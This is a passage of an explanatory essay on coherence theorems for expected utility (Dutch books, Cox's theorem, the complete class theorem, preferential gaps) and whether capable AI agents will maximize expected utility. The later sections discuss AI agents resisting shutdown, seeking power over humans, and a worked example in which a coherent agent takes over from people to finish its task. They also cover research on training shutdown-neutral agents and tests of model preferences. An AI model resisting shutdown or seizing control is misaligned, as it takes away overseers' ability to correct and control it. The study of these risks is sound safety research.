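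His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that even without a ceiling, the premise requires the same trade to be acceptable whatever the two starting outcomes are. Twenty such trades turn a sure 10 into a coin flip between −10 and 30, and Rhoda would object to them. If utilities just record which gambles someone accepts, Peterson is assuming what he wants to prove. If they measure something else, such as how good an outcome is, he needs a reason why a cautious person has to treat every unit alike. The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* also objects that Peterson begins by assuming a utility function.

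### Ice cream and humans on Mars

Almost everyone accepts probabilities for coins and urns, but many people are less comfortable with a probability that humans will walk on Mars before 2100. Carlsmith finds one with the same kind of bet that compared the deer with a ball from an urn. God has already created the world and offers a choice of two tickets. One gives the chooser an ice cream if humans reach Mars by 2100, and the other gives them an ice cream if God draws a red ball from an urn. The chooser's probability for Mars is the share of red balls at which they are indifferent between the tickets.

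The method only works if the chooser values the ice cream equally whichever event happens. It also gives no way to judge which event is more likely. Carlsmith still prefers it to asking about betting odds, because the chooser considers only one prize and never has to pay anything.

He also uses it to argue that these probabilities should follow the usual rules. His example, from 2022, is the next US presidential election. Suppose someone finds "ice cream if Trump wins" exactly as good as a ticket on 30 red balls out of 100, and "ice cream if Biden wins" as good as one on 30 blue balls. But they find "ice cream if either wins" as good as a ticket on 70 balls, made up of the red, the blue and 10 green ones. We give them the 70-ball ticket, then trade it for the "either" ticket, that for separate Trump and Biden tickets, and those for tickets on the red and blue balls. They end up with 60 balls,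 having given up the 10 green ones for nothing.

Someone who distrusts vague probabilities might always choose the urn, even when it gives only a one-in-a-zillion chance of ice cream. They would then turn down a bet that gives them ice cream if humans reach Mars, and also a bet that gives them ice cream if humans don't. Together, these two choices leave them with a two-in-a-zillion chance of ice cream instead of a certainty.

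That is a good objection to an absolute rule, but someone with a milder version of the attitude can answer it. Suppose they would swap either Mars ticket for 40 balls out of 100. Making both swaps would turn a certain ice cream into an 80% chance of one. But a person who holds both tickets is sure to get ice cream, with no vague probability involved, and can refuse to break up the pair. Carlsmith's argument again relies on separability, here the assumption that a ticket's worth doesn't depend on which other tickets the person has.

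### The Dutch book

The best-known argument for having probabilities uses betting prices. A person's fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens is the price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell it. A Dutch book is a set of bets at such prices that guarantees the person a loss. If their prices break the rules of probability, a bookie who knows no more than they do can always construct one.

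Suppose the person's fair prices are 30 cents for "Trump wins", 30 cents for "Biden wins" and 70 cents for "either wins". The bookie buys the first two tickets from them and sells them the third. The person receives 60 cents and pays 70, so they are down 10 cents before the election.

| Winner | Pays on the tickets they sold | Collects on the ticket they bought | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
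| Biden | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Someone else | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

(The essay gets the payments after the election the wrong way round, but the loss is the same.) If the price of "either" were 50 cents, the bookie would reverse all three trades, and the person would again lose 10 cents.

The Dutch book argument has obvious gaps as practical advice. People can refuse to name prices, or see the series of trades coming and decline it. They may never meet a bookie, or might even meet a generous "Czech bookie", who makes the opposite trades and guarantees them a profit from the same inconsistent prices.

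On another reading, the bets only illustrate an existing inconsistency. The person values the same thing at 60 cents when it comes as two tickets and 70 cents when it comes as one. Carlsmith agrees that this is silly, but wonders why we then need the bookie.

Carlsmith's main worry about the Dutch book argument is that fair prices presuppose something like utility. In the argument, money stands in for utility, and we ask what fraction of a unit someone would pay for a chance at the whole unit. Someone still deciding whether to have a utility function has no reason to accept that question. They can't get a utility function from von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction either, because it requires probabilities first. The urn comparison avoids this circularity by deriving probabilities from only one prize and the chances everyone accepts for urns. We can then use those probabilities to construct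 utilities.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability without bets. Suppose we give each proposition a real number for how plausible it is in the light of some background information A. Besides agreement with ordinary logic, the theorem has three conditions:

1. The plausibility of "B and C" depends only on the plausibility of B, and on that of C if B is true: plaus(B and C | A) = F(plaus(B | A), plaus(C | A and B)), for some function F.
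2. The plausibility of "not B" depends only on the plausibility of B: plaus(not B | A) = G(plaus(B | A)), for some function G.
3. F and G are monotonic, so neither switches between rising and falling as its inputs grow.

The conclusion is that we can convert these plausibilities into ordinary probabilities, and back again, without losing any information.

The product rule comes from the fact that grouping doesn't matter in logic. "B and C, and also D" is the same claim as "B, and also C and D". Let x be the plausibility of B, y that of C given B, and z that of D given both. Working out the whole claim in the two possible orders has to give the same answer, so

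F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

In other words, F is associative. This already rules out some natural choices for F, such as averaging. If the plausibilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.55, but starting with the last two gives 0.4.

A lemma due to the mathematician János Aczél shows that a suitably well-behaved associative function F becomes multiplication under some rescaling W, so that W(F(x, y)) = W(x) · W(y). Applied to plausibilities, this is the product rule, p(B and C | A) = p(B | A) · p(C | A and B). For example, we could rate a claim by how many heads in a row would be equally surprising. If rain is as surprising as one head, and wind given rain is as surprising as two, then rain and wind together are as surprising as three, so F is addition. If W(x) is ½ to the power x, the ratings 1 and 2 become ½ and ¼, and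 their product is ⅛, the chance of three heads. The condition on negation then lets us choose a scale on which the values of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

Carlsmith's conditions are too weak because they allow F and G to stay flat as their inputs change. Someone who rates everything as impossible (0), possible (½) or certain (1) satisfies all three conditions, with F picking the smaller of its two inputs. But no probabilities match these ratings, because "red", "blue" and "red or blue" can all be rated merely possible. The proof needs F to rise strictly, so that the whole becomes more plausible whenever either part does.

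Even that is not enough, because the argument from grouping only constrains F at plausibility values that actual propositions have. If there are finitely many propositions, F is unconstrained between those values. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this gap to construct a finite example that meets Cox's conditions but doesn't correspond to any probabilities. In 2003 Kevin Van Horn published a repair that requires the range of possible propositions to be rich enough to fill the gaps. A person thinking about a handful of claims doesn't meet this condition, though a defender can reply that good rules for plausibility should still work when we add claims about a few coin flips.

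Carlsmith knew of problems with some versions of Cox's theorem but hadn't looked into them, and he says the proof remained "a pretty black box" to him. Assuming the theorem works, he counts it in favour of probabilities, because its conditions mostly concern what plausibility depends on and hardly specify how to calculate it. People can't escape the theorem by avoiding bookies, but they can ask why they should care about its conditions. Someone who thinks a single number can't capture their uncertainty will object before reaching the first condition.

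### Two farms

The complete class theorem comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Carlsmith learned it mainly from abramdemski's LessWrong post *Complete Class* (2018), which points out an attraction it has over Dutch books and money pumps. Dutch books and money pumps expose a mistake by exploiting the person who makes it, whereas with the theorem we can expose the mistake by offering that person something better.

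Suppose a farmer cares only about apples and is looking at an empty field. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. On a weird farm, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. The field looks the same either way. We can write each policy as a pair of numbers, the apples it yields on the weird farm and the apples it yields on the normal farm.

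| Policy | Weird farm | Normal farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 0 | 10 |
| Plant carrots | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The farmer can also choose at random. Tossing a coin between apples and carrots gives (2.5, 5) on average. If we plot the three policies on a graph, with the weird farm on the horizontal axis and the normal farm on the vertical axis, the random mixtures fill in the triangle between them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one farm and at least as well on the other. The Pareto optimal policies here are the points on the line from (0, 10) to (5, 0).

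According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every world a chance above zero. The "if" direction is easy to prove. If a second policy did better than the first on one farm and no worse on the other, it would have a higher expected utility under any such probabilities, so the first would not maximize expected utility.

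For the other half, take a Pareto-optimal policy such as (2.5, 5). Everything better than it lies above it or to its right, and none of that region is in the triangle, so we can draw a straight line between the two. Here it is 2x + y = 10. Dividing by 3 turns the coefficients into weights that add up to 1:

⅔x + ⅓y = 10/3

We can read the weights as a probability of 2/3 for the weird farm and 1/3 for the normal one. Planting apples, planting carrots, and tossing a coin to choose between them each have an expected utility of 10/3, and no policy has a higher one. A policy that yields two apples on either farm has an expected utility of 2, and the coin toss does better on both farms.

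### When every weight can be positive

Carlsmith mentions a possible counterexample that he hadn't examined, from jessicata, a commenter on the LessWrong post. Someone has to state a probability that a coin will land heads, and their penalty is the square of the error. Saying 0 is Pareto optimal, because every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails. But 0 is the best answer in expectation only for someone who is certain of tails, because anyone who gives heads even a small chance would do better by saying a number slightly above 0.

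abramdemski conceded the point for choices with infinitely many possible actions, and thought the theorem might still hold for finite ones but didn't see how to prove it. It does hold. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the theorem for finite sets of actions and worlds, with every probability above zero. His short proof has a gap, since the reason he gives for positive weights would apply equally to the coin example. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, supply what is missing. They show that all the weights can be positive when the set of attainable results has flat sides and corners, as it does whenever a finite number of policies and their mixtures make it up. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) relies on the same fact.

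The farm example shows why corners help. Planting apples is best for any probability of the weird farm from 0 to 2/3, so if the first line we draw gives the weird farm no weight, we can tilt it slightly to give it some, and apples will still be best. The coin example has a smooth edge with a point where the only line that fits gives heads no weight, so we can't tilt it.

### Carrots at 99% and a pencil in the eye

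The theorem is sound for finite cases, but Carlsmith has three reservations about what it proves. The first is that it assumes a utility function, and *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* makes the same objection. It also assumes some expected utility, because it values a random policy on each farm at its average. Rhoda, however, values a coin flip for ten apples at 2.5 and one for five apples at 1.25, so she values tossing a coin between the crops at (1.25, 2.5). No other mixture of the two crops is better on one farm without being worse on the other, yet planting one of the crops outright has a higher expected utility whatever probabilities are assigned to the farms, so the theorem fails without the assumption about averages.

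abramdemski suggests deriving the utilities within each world from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As jessicata replied, that theorem is about lotteries, so it brings probabilities back in.

Second, the theorem doesn't require anyone to maximize expected utility with the probabilities they actually have. If the farmer is 99% sure that the farm is normal, planting apples has an expected utility of 9.9 and planting carrots only 0.05. But planting carrots is still Pareto optimal, because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. The theorem guarantees that some probabilities would justify carrots, and here any probability of at least 2/3 for the weird farm would. In jessicata's terms, this rationalizes a decision after the fact without describing how anyone made it.

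Rougier stresses that an undominated policy is not always an improvement on a dominated one. The farmer who gets two apples on either farm would lose both on the weird farm by switching to planting apples. Similarly, maximum likelihood is still the most common estimation method in practice, even though Stein's paradox shows that another method dominates it in one important setting.

The third reservation is that Pareto optimality may be too easy to achieve. Carlsmith imagines someone considering whether to stab a pencil into their eye. In some possible world, watching gods will reward this more than any other act. If we include that world, stabbing is Pareto optimal, and we can invent a similar world for any other act. The theorem therefore constrains our choices only if something limits which worlds count. Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, because Pareto optimality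 excludes many policies in small examples and few people would defend throwing away value for nothing.

### Consistent rates of exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives a simpler argument with the same appeal. Suppose someone treats an apple as worth two oranges at one market stall and five at another. They will sell an apple for three oranges at the first stall and buy one back for four at the second, which leaves them an orange short. The same can happen with tickets for "an apple if it rains" and "an orange if it is sunny", so trades across possible worlds need consistent rates too. Carlsmith thinks this gets us close to expected utility, though the rates may change as someone acquires more fruit. The rates also don't show how much of a ticket's value comes from the chance of rain and how much from liking apples.

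Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it requires every prize to be available in every state, even a sunny day in the park when it is raining everywhere. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such pairings by treating acts as propositions with expected utilities of their own. However, it doesn't yield a unique set of probabilities, and it relies on an axiom that Jeffrey admitted including "because we need it".

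## Whether capable AI agents will maximize expected utility

Carlsmith mentions once, in a parenthesis, that people disagree about whether the theorems give us reason to expect advanced AI systems to kill everyone by default, and says this dispute is part of what got him interested in the theorems. He makes no prediction about AI in the essays.

The argument behind that dispute goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and Yudkowsky has developed it in talks and essays. It has three steps:

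1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid needless losses, meaning results that are worse by their own standards than others they could have had.
2. Agents whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory are liable to suffer such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will look like expected utility maximizers.

People who give this argument usually add that such agents will gather resources and resist being shut down. The money pumps and theorems support at most the second step of the argument, because they concern how a rational agent should choose. They don't rule out irrational machines.

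### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the conclusion is empty because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever twitch it actually makes at each point in the history of the world, and 0 to anything else. Learning that a system maximizes expected utility therefore doesn't tell us what it will do.

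Shah also points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires little in a world without uncertainty. An AI that could predict everything would never face a lottery, so it would only need to rank outcomes consistently. If we think such an AI could still be dangerous, the danger must come from what it ranks highly, which the theorem doesn't constrain.

Carlsmith discusses a similar trick when he asks whether expected utility theory is too easy to satisfy. He answers that it isn't, once we know what a system prefers, because circular preferences violate the theory. But he leaves open how to tell what a physical system prefers.

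Carlsmith also doubts that twitching reveals a desire to twitch. Suppose God takes a twitching madman outside the world and offers him two buttons. One creates a world where he twitches in exactly this way, and the other creates a world where he is sane and healthy. The madman would twitch until he hit a button by accident, so he wouldn't reliably choose the world where he twitches.

This seems right, but it doesn't fix the argument about AI. If the madman's twitches don't express preferences, some AI systems might not have preferences either, and then the theorems don't apply to them. Anyone who wants to use the theorems to predict an AI's behaviour first has to show that it has preferences and that they concern outcomes in the world.

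Training may provide the missing premise that AIs care about outcomes. One commenter on Shah's essay points out that reinforcement learning often grades strategies by their later results, so a strategy of trading in circles would score poorly and disappear. Another replies that this is a good reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes, but that the reason comes from how people train them, not from the theorems. Shah himself came to think goal-directed AI was more likely, because he thought reinforcement learning with large neural networks might be enough to build powerful systems.

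### Pressure towards coherence

Coherence could make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership.

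If the program really wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, but weighs these differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, although an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. If it can notice the waste, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and more consistent programs may outcompete it.

Grace expects agents that change in this way to end up close to where they started, only less conflicted. An agent that is indifferent to trading any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. So greater coherence should usually make an agent pursue its existing goals more effectively. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans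 still have the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah mostly accepts this. He agrees that the argument works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, but he objects to the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything. For example, he thinks an AI could be very useful by predicting the consequences of people's plans and explaining them, without choosing plans of its own. Grace lists the researcher Richard Ngo as agreeing with Shah's original objection. Shah and Grace ended up agreeing that coherence may turn weak goals into strong ones and that nobody knows how quickly.

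### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the second step of the argument. He thinks an agent with clear goals can violate the completeness axiom and still avoid needless losses.

Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. It doesn't, so Thornley says it has a preferential gap. No utility function fits its preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

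Now someone offers to trade the agent the album for its egg and dollar. The agent has no preference either way, so it may accept. If they then offer it the egg alone for the album, it may accept again, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg and the dollar, so it now refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

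The rule blocks every money pump for completeness if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option X only if it can still reach something no worse than X. Suppose the rule then forbade Y for being worse than X, and left only Z, which the agent liked even less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Everything the agent could reach would then be worse than X, so it wouldn't have given X up.

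If Thornley is right, the other axioms lose support too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. He defends completeness with the same kind of pump as the one above, which works only if having turned down the egg and the dollar makes no difference to the agent's next choice. That assumption has some appeal, since they are no longer on offer. But the agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it can choose between them on any basis, including what it has already turned down.

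Carlsmith's objection to leaving the choice to God's dog gives no reason to expect a trained machine to have complete preferences, though it might persuade a person. An agent that follows Thornley's rule can also let the dog pick between the egg and the album, and it loses nothing as long as it sticks to the result.

Yudkowsky replied that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object, though an agent that follows the rule would. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something powerful that isn't a maximizer and can't be exploited. He suspected that the examples would be like rocks, which can't be exploited because they don't want anything. Thornley's agent does want things, since it would always take the extra dollar with its egg.

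Thornley grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can might well get something close to an expected utility maximizer. But he denies that an agent that starts with gaps in its preferences will have to fill them to avoid losses.

### Pizza and commitments

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, thinks agents will tend to fill the gaps in their preferences by making commitments. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. If it refuses every trade that isn't an improvement, it won't swap mushroom for anchovy, and it will miss a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. It would do better by committing in advance to make certain trades, and with enough of these commitments it would behave as if its preferences were complete.

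Thornley answers that an agent that expects the second trade will make the first. Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. But they can plan for the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that the agent can later swap anchovy for pepperoni, and it would make that swap, then accepting the anchovy gives it an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. The agent can avoid a needless loss whether it prefers this lottery to mushroom or has no preference between them.

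For agents that can't look ahead, a commitment only helps if some opportunities are likelier than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that choosing anchovy would lead to something better than mushroom, and a 50% chance that choosing mushroom would lead to something better than anchovy. An agent that chooses mushroom with probability p misses out with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. If the first kind of opportunity has a 60% chance instead, always choosing anchovy reduces the chance of missing out to 40%.

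Wentworth's argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about training. Real environments are lopsided, and training that rewards good results could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences even if the agent had no reason to fill them itself. Thornley accepts that this might be hard to avoid. He also admits that an agent has no obvious reason to protect its gaps, because filling them wouldn't lead it to do anything it now considers worse.

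### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley wants AI agents to have preferential gaps because an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run has less reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The researchers designed the reward so that agents would learn preferences only between games of the same length.

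They measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent plays a game of length l. It is highest when every length is equally likely. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that an agent made safe in this way gets much less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time, so it averages 1.5 coins when it could always get two. If the long game offered 101 coins, the agent would average 51 and still have a perfect usefulness score.

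But ignoring the extra coins is what distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference, so any agent with this kind of gap will sometimes give them up. The experiment shows that people can train simple agents to behave this way, but it doesn't settle whether a capable agent would keep its gaps, which was Thornley's own worry.

### What language models say they prefer

Researchers have started to test whether language models have coherent preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models gave fewer circular answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle,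 compared with 25% for random answers.

This is good evidence of transitivity in what models say, but the test of completeness is much weaker. The prompt told models to answer only "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap couldn't report it. Mazeika and colleagues treated confident choices as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent agent satisfies completeness without being confident, and an agent with a gap could still pick one option every time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the data developers use to align models, because the people who provide it usually have to pick a winner even when they can't compare the options.

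Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each slightly better than the last, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. As a statement improves, a model should never choose it less often. On average, models passed for only 59.5% of the comparison statements, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

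The pass rate didn't rise steadily with size among the three GPT-5.4 models, though letting them reason first helped all three:

| | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| With reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model, however. GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

These figures probably overstate how incoherent the models are, because a single small dip counts as a failure. The model with the lowest pass rate, a version of GLM-4.5 without the later stages of training, still followed a rising curve very closely. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, and Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, gave unusually flat results. Thornley also uses small improvements to tell a gap from indifference, so a similar experiment could look for gaps. The scoring here can't detect them, because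 it counts a model that doesn't respond to an improvement as coherent.

There is less evidence about choices under risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that models' choices changed smoothly as the options changed and that models reliably avoided options that were plainly worse. The models' near-perfect scores for "completeness" mostly reflect whether they picked something from the menu. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. This is different from the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Buchanan and Foster didn't test.

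### What models do

A model's answers to hypothetical questions may not match its behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Some tasks were questions and others were professional work.

For the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Part of the trend came from weaker models that tended to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. Without the models most biased by position, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For professional work it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

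Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in because these models' choices between tasks are incoherent, whatever the cause. That makes sense if we want to know whether a model has consistent preferences about tasks. But a model that always picks the first option is consistent about position. Shah's problem applies here too, since whether the model's behaviour counts as coherent depends on what we assume it cares about. Wang and colleagues also cite another 2026 study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

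In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes that match their stated preferences. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

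A utility function can predict a model's answers very well without predicting how hard the model works. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work done after a plain request to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The prize did have some effect, because the models' work got worse when they were promised funding for something harmful.

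None of the coherence tests in these studies, which all appeared by August 2026, follows an agent through a long task. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), though the models didn't know this would happen. The results support the claim that more capable models give more transitive answers, but they are much weaker evidence that models act like expected utility maximizers over days of work.

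### Coherence and power

Carlsmith has made a separate case that AI could be an existential risk, in a 2021 report and again in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises, which concern what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
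4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. This will grow until humanity loses power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these premises refers to expected utility or the axioms. According to Thorstad, the third and fourth rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Arguments of this kind often assume that AIs will pursue goals roughly as an expected utility maximizer does, so the dispute about coherence is still relevant to them. But they also require a claim about which goals AIs will have.

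Suppose an agent gives completing its task a utility of 1, and has a 90% chance of success if it leaves people in charge and a 99% chance if it takes over. If it gives taking over itself a utility of −10, taking over has an expected utility of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, compared with 0.9 for leaving people in charge, so it leaves them in charge. If it gives taking over a utility of only −0.05, taking over has an expected utility of 0.94, so it takes over. Both agents are coherent, and taking over would make both more likely to complete the task.

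Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument haven't shown that AIs will be like the second agent. He suggests that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally. But GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give us reason to doubt that such answers show what a model will work towards.
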